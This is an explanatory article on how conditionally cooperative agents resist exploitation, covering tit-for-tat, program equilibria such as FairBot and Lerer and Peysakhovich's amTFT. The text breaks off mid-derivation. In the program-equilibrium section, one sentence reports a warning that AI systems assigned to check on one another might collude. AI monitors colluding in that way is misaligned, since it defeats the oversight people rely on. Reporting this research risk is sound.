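# What conditionally cooperative deep reinforcement learning agents guarantee against exploitation

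## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and the move to deep reinforcement learning

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off when everyone does so. Trade barriers and overfishing are standard examples. A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner passes some test of good behaviour, and stops when the partner fails. Since about 2017, researchers have built conditional cooperators with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They want an agent that benefits from cooperation where it is possible and that a selfish partner cannot exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) pursues the same aim with language models, looking for a strategy that gives rational partners a reason to cooperate and that stops cooperating with those who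 do not.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* sets the payoffs at 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector).

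A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other player's given strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a single round, defection is the best response to any strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though the players would each earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

Repetition can change this, but only if the players do not know which round will be the last. If they know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the argument runs all the way back to the start. In a game with no known end, theorists add up payoffs with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff that arrives t rounds from now counts δ^t times its face value, either because the player is impatient or because the game may stop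 before then. A stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is then worth

$$r_0 + \delta r_1 + \delta^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Endless mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), which comes to 30 when δ is 0.9.

Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. A player who defects against it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or 14 when δ is 0.9. Cooperation is the better choice whenever δ is at least 1/2.

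Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Because it forgives a defector who cooperates again, the other player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. This yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a stream worth 5/(1 − δ²), or about 26.3 when δ is 0.9. That is still less than the 30 from steady cooperation. But because tit-for-tat forgives, the other player must be more patient for steady cooperation to be the most profitable course, and δ must now be at least 2/3.

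### A strategy to commit to

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates when the other player defects, it forgives once the other player cooperates again, and it is simple enough for other players to understand and adapt to.

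Tit-for-tat's tournament record deserves less weight than it often gets. No strategy is best against every field of opponents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication of Axelrod's set-up, twenty years after his book. Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and they keep taking turns defecting. If errors occur at any steady rate, however small, the players' long-run average payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random. With the payoffs above, that is 2.25 a round, compared with 3 for error-free play.

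Machine learning took up a different argument for tit-for-tat, based on incentives. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that if one player commits to tit-for-tat, the other player's best response is to always cooperate. They add that, for this reason, two players using tit-for-tat are not in equilibrium.

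That claim is too strong under the ordinary definition of equilibrium. Against tit-for-tat, another tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator both earn 30, so both strategies are best responses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a pair of tit-for-tat players as a Nash equilibrium when the future matters enough. The claim does hold under a stricter definition, subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to be a best response from every situation that could arise, including those that normal play never reaches. Suppose again that one of two tit-for-tat players has just defected by mistake. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3. If it lets the defection pass, both return to cooperation and it earns 30, so a self-interested player would not retaliate.

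MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* works through this test with slightly different payoffs and finds a single discount factor at which tit-for-tat passes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat fails at every discount factor, because cooperating at the start requires δ of at least 2/3, while continuing to defect after a round of mutual defection requires δ of at most 1/4. Grim trigger passes for patient players, because once both sides defect for ever, neither can do better than defect.

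Lerer and Peysakhovich defend recommending a strategy whose threats its owner would rather not carry out on the grounds that an equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies, and a designer chooses only one of them. Repeated games also have many equilibria. The "folk theorem" states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above the level each can secure alone, and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium as well. Knowing that a strategy belongs to some equilibrium therefore gives a designer little guidance about deploying it among strangers. However, a designer can fix the agent's behaviour in advance, including its threats, so that a self-interested partner will cooperate. This reasoning depends on the partner recognising or learning the strategy and then responding sensibly.

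### Games with states

Deep reinforcement learning deals with richer games than a choice between two moves. A Markov game is a game played over many steps in which there is always a current state, such as the position on a board. At each step both players act, each receives a reward, and a new state follows with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions:

$$\tau : S \times A_1 \times A_2 \to \Delta(S)$$

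Here S is the set of states, A₁ and A₂ are the players' actions, and Δ(S) stands for probability distributions over states. A policy is a complete rule of behaviour, which assigns to every state the probabilities of the player's actions:

$$\pi_i : S \to \Delta(A_i)$$

The value function gives the discounted reward that player i can expect from state s onwards if the players follow policies π₁ and π₂:

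$$V^i(s,\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^i_0 + \delta r^i_1 + \delta^2 r^i_2 + \dots\right]$$

The Q-function answers a narrower question, namely what player i can expect if it takes one particular action a now and everyone follows the policies afterwards:

$$Q^i(s,a,\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^i_0 + \delta V^i(s_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)\right]$$

where s₁ is the next state. The difference between two Q-values measures what a single action gained or cost. Take two unconditional cooperators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with δ at 0.9. Cooperating has a Q-value of 30, and defecting once has a Q-value of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, so one defection gains 2. If the partner plays tit-for-tat instead, defecting once and cooperating ever after yields 5, then 0, then 3 for good, which is worth 29.3, and the gain has turned into a loss. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich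 built, uses such differences to decide when to punish.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Markov game if the state records the last pair of moves. Tit-for-tat is then the policy of cooperating in states where the partner has just cooperated. A policy that depends only on the current board cannot reward earlier cooperation, so in games like those below the state must include some record of the partner's past behavior.

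Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' values. A game is a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, meaning that at least one player can always gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates unconditionally.

### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each move is labelled as cooperation or defection, so anyone who watches a round knows who defected. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) argue that real dilemmas are seldom this clear, because cooperation takes a sequence of actions, comes in degrees, and often affects the payoffs only later.

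In the game Coins, two players move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board where coins in the two players' colours appear from time to time. A player who moves onto a coin of either colour receives 1 point, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The best joint policy is for each player to collect only its own colour, though each is tempted to take every coin. None of the four actions always means "defect". A step to the left may take the other player's coin in one position, lead towards the player's own coin by the shortest route in another, and serve no purpose in a third. Two players may also cooperate by different routes, so an observer who compares a partner's steps with one prescribed path will mistake some cooperative moves for defection.

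A rough calculation shows that Coins still has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that coins appear one at a time in a random colour, and that two players who both want a coin are equally likely to reach it first. Two cooperators then earn 0.5 each per coin. Two defectors earn 0 each, because their losses from the other's thefts cancel their gains from taking coins. A lone defector earns 0.75 and its victim loses 0.25. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also gives 0.5 and 0 for the two symmetric cases, but it gives the lone defector 1.5 because it assumes that an agent picks up a coin at every step. Coins is still used as a test. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that play it against each other.

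The Pong Player's Dilemma alters the Atari game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth. A player who scores a point receives 1, and the player who concedes it loses 2. Every point therefore reduces the pair's total reward by 1, and the cooperative policy is to keep the ball in play. An agent has to learn this from pixels, where a stroke meant to win the point may look much like one meant to keep the rally going.

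### What selfish training produces

The usual way to train agents for two-player games is self-play. Two learners play thousands of games against each other, and the algorithm gradually shifts each one's policy towards the actions that brought it more reward. Each learner treats the other as part of its environment. Self-play has produced very strong players of Go and other games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

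Lerer and Peysakhovich ran self-play in two versions. In the selfish version each agent received its own reward, and in the cooperative version each received the sum of both rewards. They trained 100 replicates for Coins and 18 for the Pong game. Selfish training ended in defection in both: the agents grabbed coins of every colour, and in Pong they played to score. Cooperative training produced agents that left the other's coins alone and hit the ball gently to and fro. Matches between the resulting policies give each game a payoff table of its own, here with the average total per player:

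| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Coins | 68 | 109 | −56 | 2 |
| Pong Player's Dilemma | −1 | 13 | −26 | −7 |

The order of the payoffs is the same in all three rows, which is essentially the test that Wang and colleagues propose for calling a Markov game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Selfish self-play leads to the payoffs in the last column, while cooperative self-play leads to those in the first but produces agents with no defence against a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, found that selfish training had the same result in a fishing game where neither agent can observe the other's catch.

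Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether selfish learners with some memory would discover tit-for-tat for themselves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The conditions were favourable, since the learners could condition on the last pair of moves, every game began as if both had just cooperated, and they could have learned either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the reward for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma. This is because an untrained partner cooperates about half the time whatever the other player does, and against such a partner cooperation earns an average of 1.5 a round and defection 3. By the time reciprocity would be worthwhile, both learners have moved towards defection, and each one's best response to a defecting partner is to defect.

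This outcome is usual but not inevitable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of learners that reach high cooperation at some settings of the learning rate and discount factor, and complete defection at others. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), pairs of selfish gradient learners still typically end in mutual defection, but a large population whose members learn at different speeds can settle on a generous form of tit-for-tat. A designer whose single agent will face one unknown partner cannot count on either route to cooperation.

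### Three promises

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore build reciprocity in by hand. Their agents learn a cooperative and a defecting policy separately, and a fixed rule switches between the two during play. They promise three things about such an agent. First, it will cooperate with a copy of itself and earn about as much as it would if both cooperated unconditionally. Second, against a partner who always defects, it will earn only a little less than if it had defected from the start, which is one of several meanings of "not exploitable". Third, a partner who wants the highest reward for itself will do best by cooperating.

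## Five things that "not exploitable" can mean

Lerer and Peysakhovich measure an agent's safety only against a trained defector. Most partners are not pure defectors, though, and writers on game theory use "unexploitable" and neighbouring words ("unbeatable", "competitive", "defensible") for several other guarantees. It helps to keep five properties apart:

1. The agent never cooperates in a round in which its partner defects.
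2. The agent earns at least its security level, which is the highest average payoff a player can secure whatever the other player does.
3. The agent never earns much less than its partner.
4. Against a partner who always defects, the agent loses little compared with defecting itself.
5. The partner cannot gain by doing anything other than cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the security level is 1 a round, because a defector earns at least 1 whatever happens and a cooperator may earn 0. Four familiar strategies then compare as follows, where "in total" means over the whole game, however long it lasts:

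| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of cooperating with a defector | any number | none | one at most | one each time the partner turns to defection |
| Shortfall from the security level | up to 1 a round | none | up to 1 in total | up to 1 in total |
| Lead the partner can build up | up to 5 a round | none | up to 5 in total | up to 5 in total |
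| Loss to a pure defector | 1 a round | none | 1 in total | 1 in total |
| Cooperation is the partner's best choice | never | never | if δ is at least 1/2 | if δ is at least 2/3 |

Always-defect satisfies the first four properties without any allowance. It fails the fifth, since its partner earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. An agent that satisfies the first four properties can therefore be trivial to build and useless for sustaining cooperation.

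Generous tit-for-tat has the opposite properties. It cooperates after cooperation and, for example, one time in ten after a defection. With δ at 0.9, a self-interested partner still does best by cooperating throughout. But a pure defector gets a payoff of 5 in about one round in ten for as long as the game lasts. The generous player earns 0.9 a round on average, which is below the security level and 0.5 less than its partner earns.

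Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, shows how little a test against a pure defector can reveal. Against a pure defector, its total falls 2 points below the security level, and no partner can push it lower. But a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers its defection, and earns 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on. That partner averages 4 points per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

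### A loss in total, per round or in the long run

"Much" and "little" mean different things depending on how one adds up the losses. Suppose three agents meet a partner who always defects. The first plays grim trigger. The second punishes each defection with nine rounds of defection and then tries cooperation again. The third does the same, except that its punishments last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, doubling each time. Every attempt at cooperation costs 1 point compared with defecting:

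| Agent | Loss after 1,000 rounds | Loss after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Nine rounds of punishment each time | 100 | 100,000 |
| Punishments that double | 10 | 20 |

Grim trigger's total loss has a fixed limit. The agent with nine-round punishments has only a per-round guarantee of 0.1, and its total loss keeps growing as the game continues. The total loss of the agent with doubling punishments also grows without limit, but so slowly that its average per round tends to zero. Any agent that keeps giving a defector another chance has no fixed limit on its total loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich concede in a footnote that a defector would exploit their agent infinitely often in an endless game, and suggest punishing each relapse more harshly than the last as a possible remedy.

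A guarantee about the long-run average is the weakest of the three, because no finite number of rounds affects that average. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, calls a strategy unbeatable if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as every other player's. An agent that cooperates unconditionally for a million rounds and then switches to tit-for-tat meets that definition, even though a defector could be five million points ahead by the time it switches.

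*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) uses totals rather than averages because averaging would make an opponent indifferent to a finite number of small advantages, and the paper is concerned with opponents who care about them. It calls a strategy "not subject to a money pump" if the opponent's total lead has a finite limit, and "essentially unbeatable" if that limit is no larger than the biggest gap possible in a single round.

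Discounting hides the difference between these cases. When δ is below 1, every discounted total is finite, even the loss of an unconditional cooperator to a defector, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. A finite discounted loss is therefore not evidence in an agent's favour until one compares its size with the payoffs at stake.

### Never cooperating with a defector

When both players move simultaneously and neither has any information about the other's current move, only always-defect satisfies the first property. If an agent cooperates with any nonzero probability at some point, some possible partner defects at that point. To cooperate and still satisfy the property, an agent needs some information about its partner's current move.

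In one branch of game theory, programs get this knowledge by reading each other's source code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. The simplest program that meets this standard and still cooperates with a copy of itself is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. However, two versions of CliqueBot defect against each other even if their code differs only in something irrelevant, such as an added comment.

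FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. FairBot's opponent earns 3 by cooperating in a way that FairBot can verify, and at most 1 otherwise. So FairBot has all five properties in a single round.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to wait for the other. They cooperate, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □p for "there is a proof of p". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □p → p, then it can prove p itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Each program cooperates once it has a proof that the other will, so

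$$\Box A \to B, \qquad \Box B \to A.$$

A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, and hence

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B).$$

Löb's theorem then yields a proof of "A and B". Each program therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate. The argument does not require identical code, or even identical proof systems.

These FairBots have unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of this result for programs that only consider proofs up to a given number of characters. If the limit is too low, both programs defect. Once it is high enough, they cooperate, and so do differently written programs that follow the same principle.

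FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of an unconditional cooperator. A partner therefore does best against PrudentBot by cooperating conditionally, since unconditional cooperation earns 0.

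This guarantee requires the agent to have its partner's code, enough time to search for a proof, and a partner simple enough for a proof to exist. It also depends on the soundness of the proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly in its computer-checked version of the theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other, for instance because one can query the other but not read it. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a model where the more successful programs spread. They warn that AI systems whose job is to check on one another might use such knowledge to collude.

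*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. It therefore studies programs that simulate their opponent instead of reasoning about it. One of these, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other for ever.

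The drawback is that the program now cooperates with a defector with probability ε. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an ε of 0.05, it earns 0.95 on average against a defector instead of 1. Cooper and colleagues observe that the chain of simulations works like a repeated game that may stop after any round. With the same payoffs, cooperation is the opponent's best reply if ε is at most 1/3, just as tit-for-tat needs δ to be at least 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other in equilibrium, so the two approaches are compatible.

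A deep reinforcement learning agent that meets a stranger usually can't read the stranger's code or run a copy of it. It learns of a defection only after it happens, so it must accept some loss. The remaining properties describe ways to limit that loss.

### Tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 behind

Tit-for-tat's total payoff never trails its partner's by more than 5, whatever the partner does. To prove it, let f be 5 for a defection and 0 for cooperation. Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the partner's moves and y₀, y₁, y₂ for tit-for-tat's. In round t the partner's payoff exceeds tit-for-tat's by f(xₜ) − f(yₜ), which is 5 if only the partner defects, −5 if only tit-for-tat defects, and 0 if they make the same move. Tit-for-tat copies, so yₜ is the same move as xₜ₋₁, and when one adds up the rounds almost everything cancels:

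$$\sum_{t=0}^{n}\left[f(x_t)-f(y_t)\right] = f(x_n)-f(y_0) = f(x_n) \le 5$$

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so f(y₀) is zero in the last step. The partner is therefore 5 ahead if it defected in the latest round and level if it cooperated. A thousand defections in a row put it no further ahead than one does, and it has to lose that lead before it can gain another 5. The limit of 5 also holds for discounted payoffs.

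This is a special case of a theorem in Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper's *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013). The theorem covers symmetric two-player games with any number of actions and an opponent who knows in advance exactly how tit-for-tat will respond. Tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in exact potential games and in no others. In an exact potential game, changes in a single function of the two actions equal what either player would gain by switching. Every symmetric game with two actions per player qualifies. In such games the same limit applies to any rule that copies the opponent's last move whenever the opponent earned more and otherwise either copies it or stays put. This class of rules includes always-defect and grim trigger but not tit-for-two-tats.

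The theorem also shows where copying fails. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that tit-for-tat will repeat her last move can play whatever beats that move and win every round. Duersch and colleagues proved a related result for the rule "imitate the best", which copies the opponent only after earning less. An opponent can make unlimited gains against this rule if and only if the game contains a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which every action loses to some other. The question arose from an experiment in which people played a market game against several computer programs and, on average, easily beat all except the imitator.

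Players in deep reinforcement learning games have many more than two courses of action, so the result for two-action games does not necessarily hold there. An agent that switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy resembles tit-for-tat, but its partner can use any policy, including one that does well against both of the agent's policies.

### Keeping level is not the same as being safe

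A player can earn as much as its partner while both do badly. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma limits how badly they can do, because the two players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every round. A player that earns at least half of the total therefore averages at least 1 a round, which is the security level.

Tit-for-tat's total never drops more than 1 point below the security level. The strategy earns 0 when it cooperates and the partner defects. Before that can happen again, the partner must cooperate while tit-for-tat is still defecting, which earns tit-for-tat 5. So every 0, except possibly the last, is followed by a 5.

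The argument fails if exploitation lowers the players' combined payoff enough. If the lone cooperator's payoff is −4 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and the security level is still 1. But a lone defector and a lone cooperator now earn 5 − 4 = 1 between them, less than the 2 they would get from mutual defection. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gives tit-for-tat −4, 5, −4, 5 and so on, an average of 0.5. Tit-for-tat therefore falls behind its security level by half a point a round on average, and the total loss grows without limit.

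Tit-for-tat's other guarantees still hold after the change. It never trails by more than 9 points, loses only 5 points in total to a pure defector, and makes cooperation the best choice for any partner whose δ is at least 1/2. The alternating partner averages 0.5 when it could have had 3 by cooperating, so the danger comes from a malfunctioning or hostile partner rather than a self-interested one.

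Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, give the condition that rules this out: the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator must together exceed twice the payoff for mutual defection. We can apply it to the payoffs that Lerer and Peysakhovich measured if we treat the trained policies as single moves. The condition holds easily in Coins, where the sum is 53 and twice the mutual-defection payoff is 4, but only just in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where the figures are −13 and −14.

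Losing little to a pure defector is a weaker guarantee than reaching the security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that never falls far below the security level cannot lose much to a defector, because defecting against a defector earns exactly that level. In a Markov game, the payoff from mutual defection can differ from the security level. The defecting policy comes from selfish training against another selfish learner, and other policies may have a better worst case. A partner who pursues its own reward also may not be the one who harms the agent most.

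### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Hilbe and colleagues identify exactly which strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma score at least as well as any opponent and which ones make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. They focus on strategies that remember only the previous round, but the opponent can use any strategy.

A competitive strategy, which later writers call a rival, never earns less than its opponent. When δ is below 1, the definition leaves no room even for a single early loss, so a competitive strategy must never be the first to cooperate. Two such strategies defect against each other for ever. Write p_CD for the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the opponent defected, p_DC for the reverse case, and p_DD for the probability of cooperating after mutual defection. A strategy with one round of memory is competitive if and only if it defects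 in the first round, has p_DD = 0 and satisfies

$$\delta\,(p_{CD}+p_{DC}) \le 1.$$

Always-defect and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection meet these conditions, but ordinary tit-for-tat does not. Its allowance of 5 points lets it cooperate on the first move, and that allowance shrinks to zero only when δ equals 1 and payoffs are long-run averages.

A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and it ensures that whenever its own average payoff falls below 3, the opponent's does too. An opponent can then get 3 only by cooperating throughout, and can never get more. This is a strict form of the fifth property. To find out whether a strategy with one round of memory has it, one needs to try only two kinds of cheat. The first always defects. The second defects, cooperates until both players have cooperated again, and then defects once more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these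 cheats earn less than 3 a round if

$$2\delta\,p_{DD} - 2\delta\,(1-p_{CD}) + 2(1-\delta) < 0,$$
$$2\delta\,p_{DC} - 3\delta\,(1-p_{CD}) + 2(1-\delta) < 0.$$

The conditions reduce to δ > 2/3 for tit-for-tat and δ > 1/2 for grim trigger. If grim trigger fails them, so does every other strategy with one round of memory, because no threat is harsher than permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat meets the conditions if it forgives fewer than about 26 per cent of defections.

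A player can be a partner and still fall further and further behind an opponent who refuses to cooperate, as the generous version shows. Giving the opponent an incentive to cooperate also doesn't guarantee a fair division, since extortion strategies make cooperation the opponent's best reply while keeping most of the gains. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, include fairness in their definition. They call an algorithm non-exploitable if the opponent has no incentive to respond with one that holds the first algorithm to a fair payoff or less.

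Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, look for strategies that are both partners and rivals, which they call friendly rivals. When payoffs are long-run averages without discounting, as they are in this paper, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both qualify if nobody ever makes a mistake. Neither qualifies if players occasionally defect by accident, because a friendly rival must forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one, although the move is the same in both cases.

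Murase and Baek checked every strategy that makes no random choices and remembers up to three rounds. None of the 16 strategies with one round of memory is a friendly rival under occasional errors. With two rounds of memory, 8 out of 65,536 are. With three rounds, about 7 trillion are, or one in 2.6 million.

They single out one of these, CAPRI, because a person can follow its rules. CAPRI cooperates after mutual cooperation. If the other player breaks mutual cooperation, it defects once in response, and it accepts the same punishment when it defects by mistake. After mutual defection, it resumes cooperating if either player cooperates. In all other cases it defects. When one of two CAPRI players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players would instead keep taking turns defecting. CAPRI's rules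 do not depend on the exact payoffs, but each player must know which moves in the last three rounds were defections.

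## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: a theorem about the partner's incentives

In Coins or Pong, an agent cannot copy its partner's last move as tit-for-tat does. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), instead estimates how much its partner gained by departing from cooperation, defects long enough for the partner to lose more than that, and then cooperates again. If the estimates are right, the partner never benefits overall from departing from cooperation.

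### Two policies from two reward schedules

The agent needs a cooperative policy, π^C, and a defecting policy, π^D. They come from the cooperative and selfish versions of self-play described earlier, which differ only in the rewards the learners receive.

Each run produces two policies, one for each player. The agent keeps both because it needs the partner's policy from the cooperative pair to predict what a cooperative partner would do in a given position.

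This recipe is attractive because it requires no new learning algorithm. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that wherever ordinary self-play can produce good players of a zero-sum game, as it can for Atari games, the same method with altered rewards can produce the parts of a conditional cooperator. The Pong policies came from a standard algorithm and a small network. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, who reused them, the network had four convolutional layers and took as input the screen, shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels, and the change since the previous frame. Training took 38,000 games.

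The theory assumes that the cooperative pair of policies exactly maximises the players' joint reward, and that the defecting pair is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing policy while the other does not. Training by self-play does not guarantee either condition.

### The debit: what the partner gained

Suppose the game is in state s, the agent is cooperating, and the partner takes action a. Let a^C be the action that the partner's cooperative policy would have chosen. The debit is the difference between two Q-values:

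$$d = Q^2(s,a,\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C) - Q^2(s,a^C,\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C)$$

Both terms assume that the two players follow their cooperative policies from the next step onwards, so the debit measures only how much this one action is worth to the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection has a debit of 2, as in the earlier example with two unconditional cooperators.

This solves the problem that actions in a Markov game aren't inherently cooperative or uncooperative. In Coins, a partner who walks to its own coin by a different route from the cooperative policy's gets a debit of zero if the route is equally short. A step towards the agent's coin also gets no debit, because the calculation assumes that the partner will cooperate from then on. The debit appears when the partner takes the coin. In Pong the debit appears earlier. If a hard stroke into the corner would beat a cooperative opponent three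 times in ten, the partner gets a debit of about 0.3 as soon as it hits the ball, whether or not the agent then reaches it.

The debit measures the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. In Coins, a thief gains 1 point and the victim loses 2, and amTFT bases its punishment on the 1-point gain. The gap would be much wider if the Prisoner's Dilemma had a third move that, against a cooperator, earned the partner 3, the same as cooperation, but left the agent with −10. The debit for this move would be zero, so amTFT would never punish it. A self-interested partner would be indifferent between this move and cooperation.

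### How long the punishment lasts

When the debit is positive, the agent enters a punishment phase. It plays its defecting policy for k steps and then returns to its cooperative policy, whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Write π^{D_kC} for the policy of defecting for k steps and cooperating afterwards, and s′ for the state that follows the partner's deviation. The agent needs the smallest k for which

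$$V^2(s',\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C) - V^2(s',\pi_1^{D_kC},\pi_2^{D_kC}) > \frac{d}{\delta}$$

The left-hand side is the partner's loss from the punishment, counted from the moment the punishment starts. The division by δ accounts for the partner's extra step of discounting, because the punishment starts one step after the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the two values in the opposite order in their main text, which would require the punishment to leave the partner better off. The proof in their appendix uses the order given here.

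In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round of punishment costs the partner 2, the difference between the 3 it would have earned and the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The condition becomes

$$2 + 2\delta + \dots + 2\delta^{k-1} > \frac{2}{\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k > 1.$$

One round of punishment is never enough, because the partner loses 2 points one round after gaining 2, and later points count for less. Two rounds are enough if δ is above about 0.62, and three if it is above about 0.54. At δ = 1/2 or below, even permanent punishment is too weak.

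With δ at 0.9, k is therefore 2. A partner who defects once and then cooperates for good earns 5, 1, 1, 3, 3 and so on, worth about 28.6, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A partner who defects in every round earns 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, worth about 24.8.

The calculation uses the partner's discount factor, δ, which the agent has to assume. Suppose the agent assumes 0.9 and chooses two rounds of punishment, but the partner's δ is actually 0.6. The partner then loses 2 × (0.6 + 0.36) = 1.92 in present value, slightly less than the 2 it gained, so it still benefits from defecting. One defence is to multiply the debit by a factor α greater than 1 before choosing k. With α at 2 and an assumed δ of 0.9, the punishment lasts three rounds, which is also enough to deter the less patient partner.

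### The theorem and its proof

Let d* be the largest debit that any action can earn the partner in any state. Write V_C(s) for what the partner can expect from state s onwards if both players follow their cooperative policies, and V_D(s) for what it can expect if both follow their defecting policies. Theorem 1 of Lerer and Peysakhovich requires that, at every state s,

$$V_C(s) - V_D(s) > d^*/\delta$$

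The theorem assumes that the partner would lose more if cooperation ended for good than it could ever gain from one deviation. A partner facing amTFT then earns the most by playing its cooperative policy while the agent cooperates and its defecting policy while the agent punishes. If the game begins in cooperation and nobody makes a mistake, this partner always cooperates and the agent never punishes it.

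In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and permanent defection 1/(1 − δ), and d* is 2. The requirement is

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} > \frac{2}{\delta},$$

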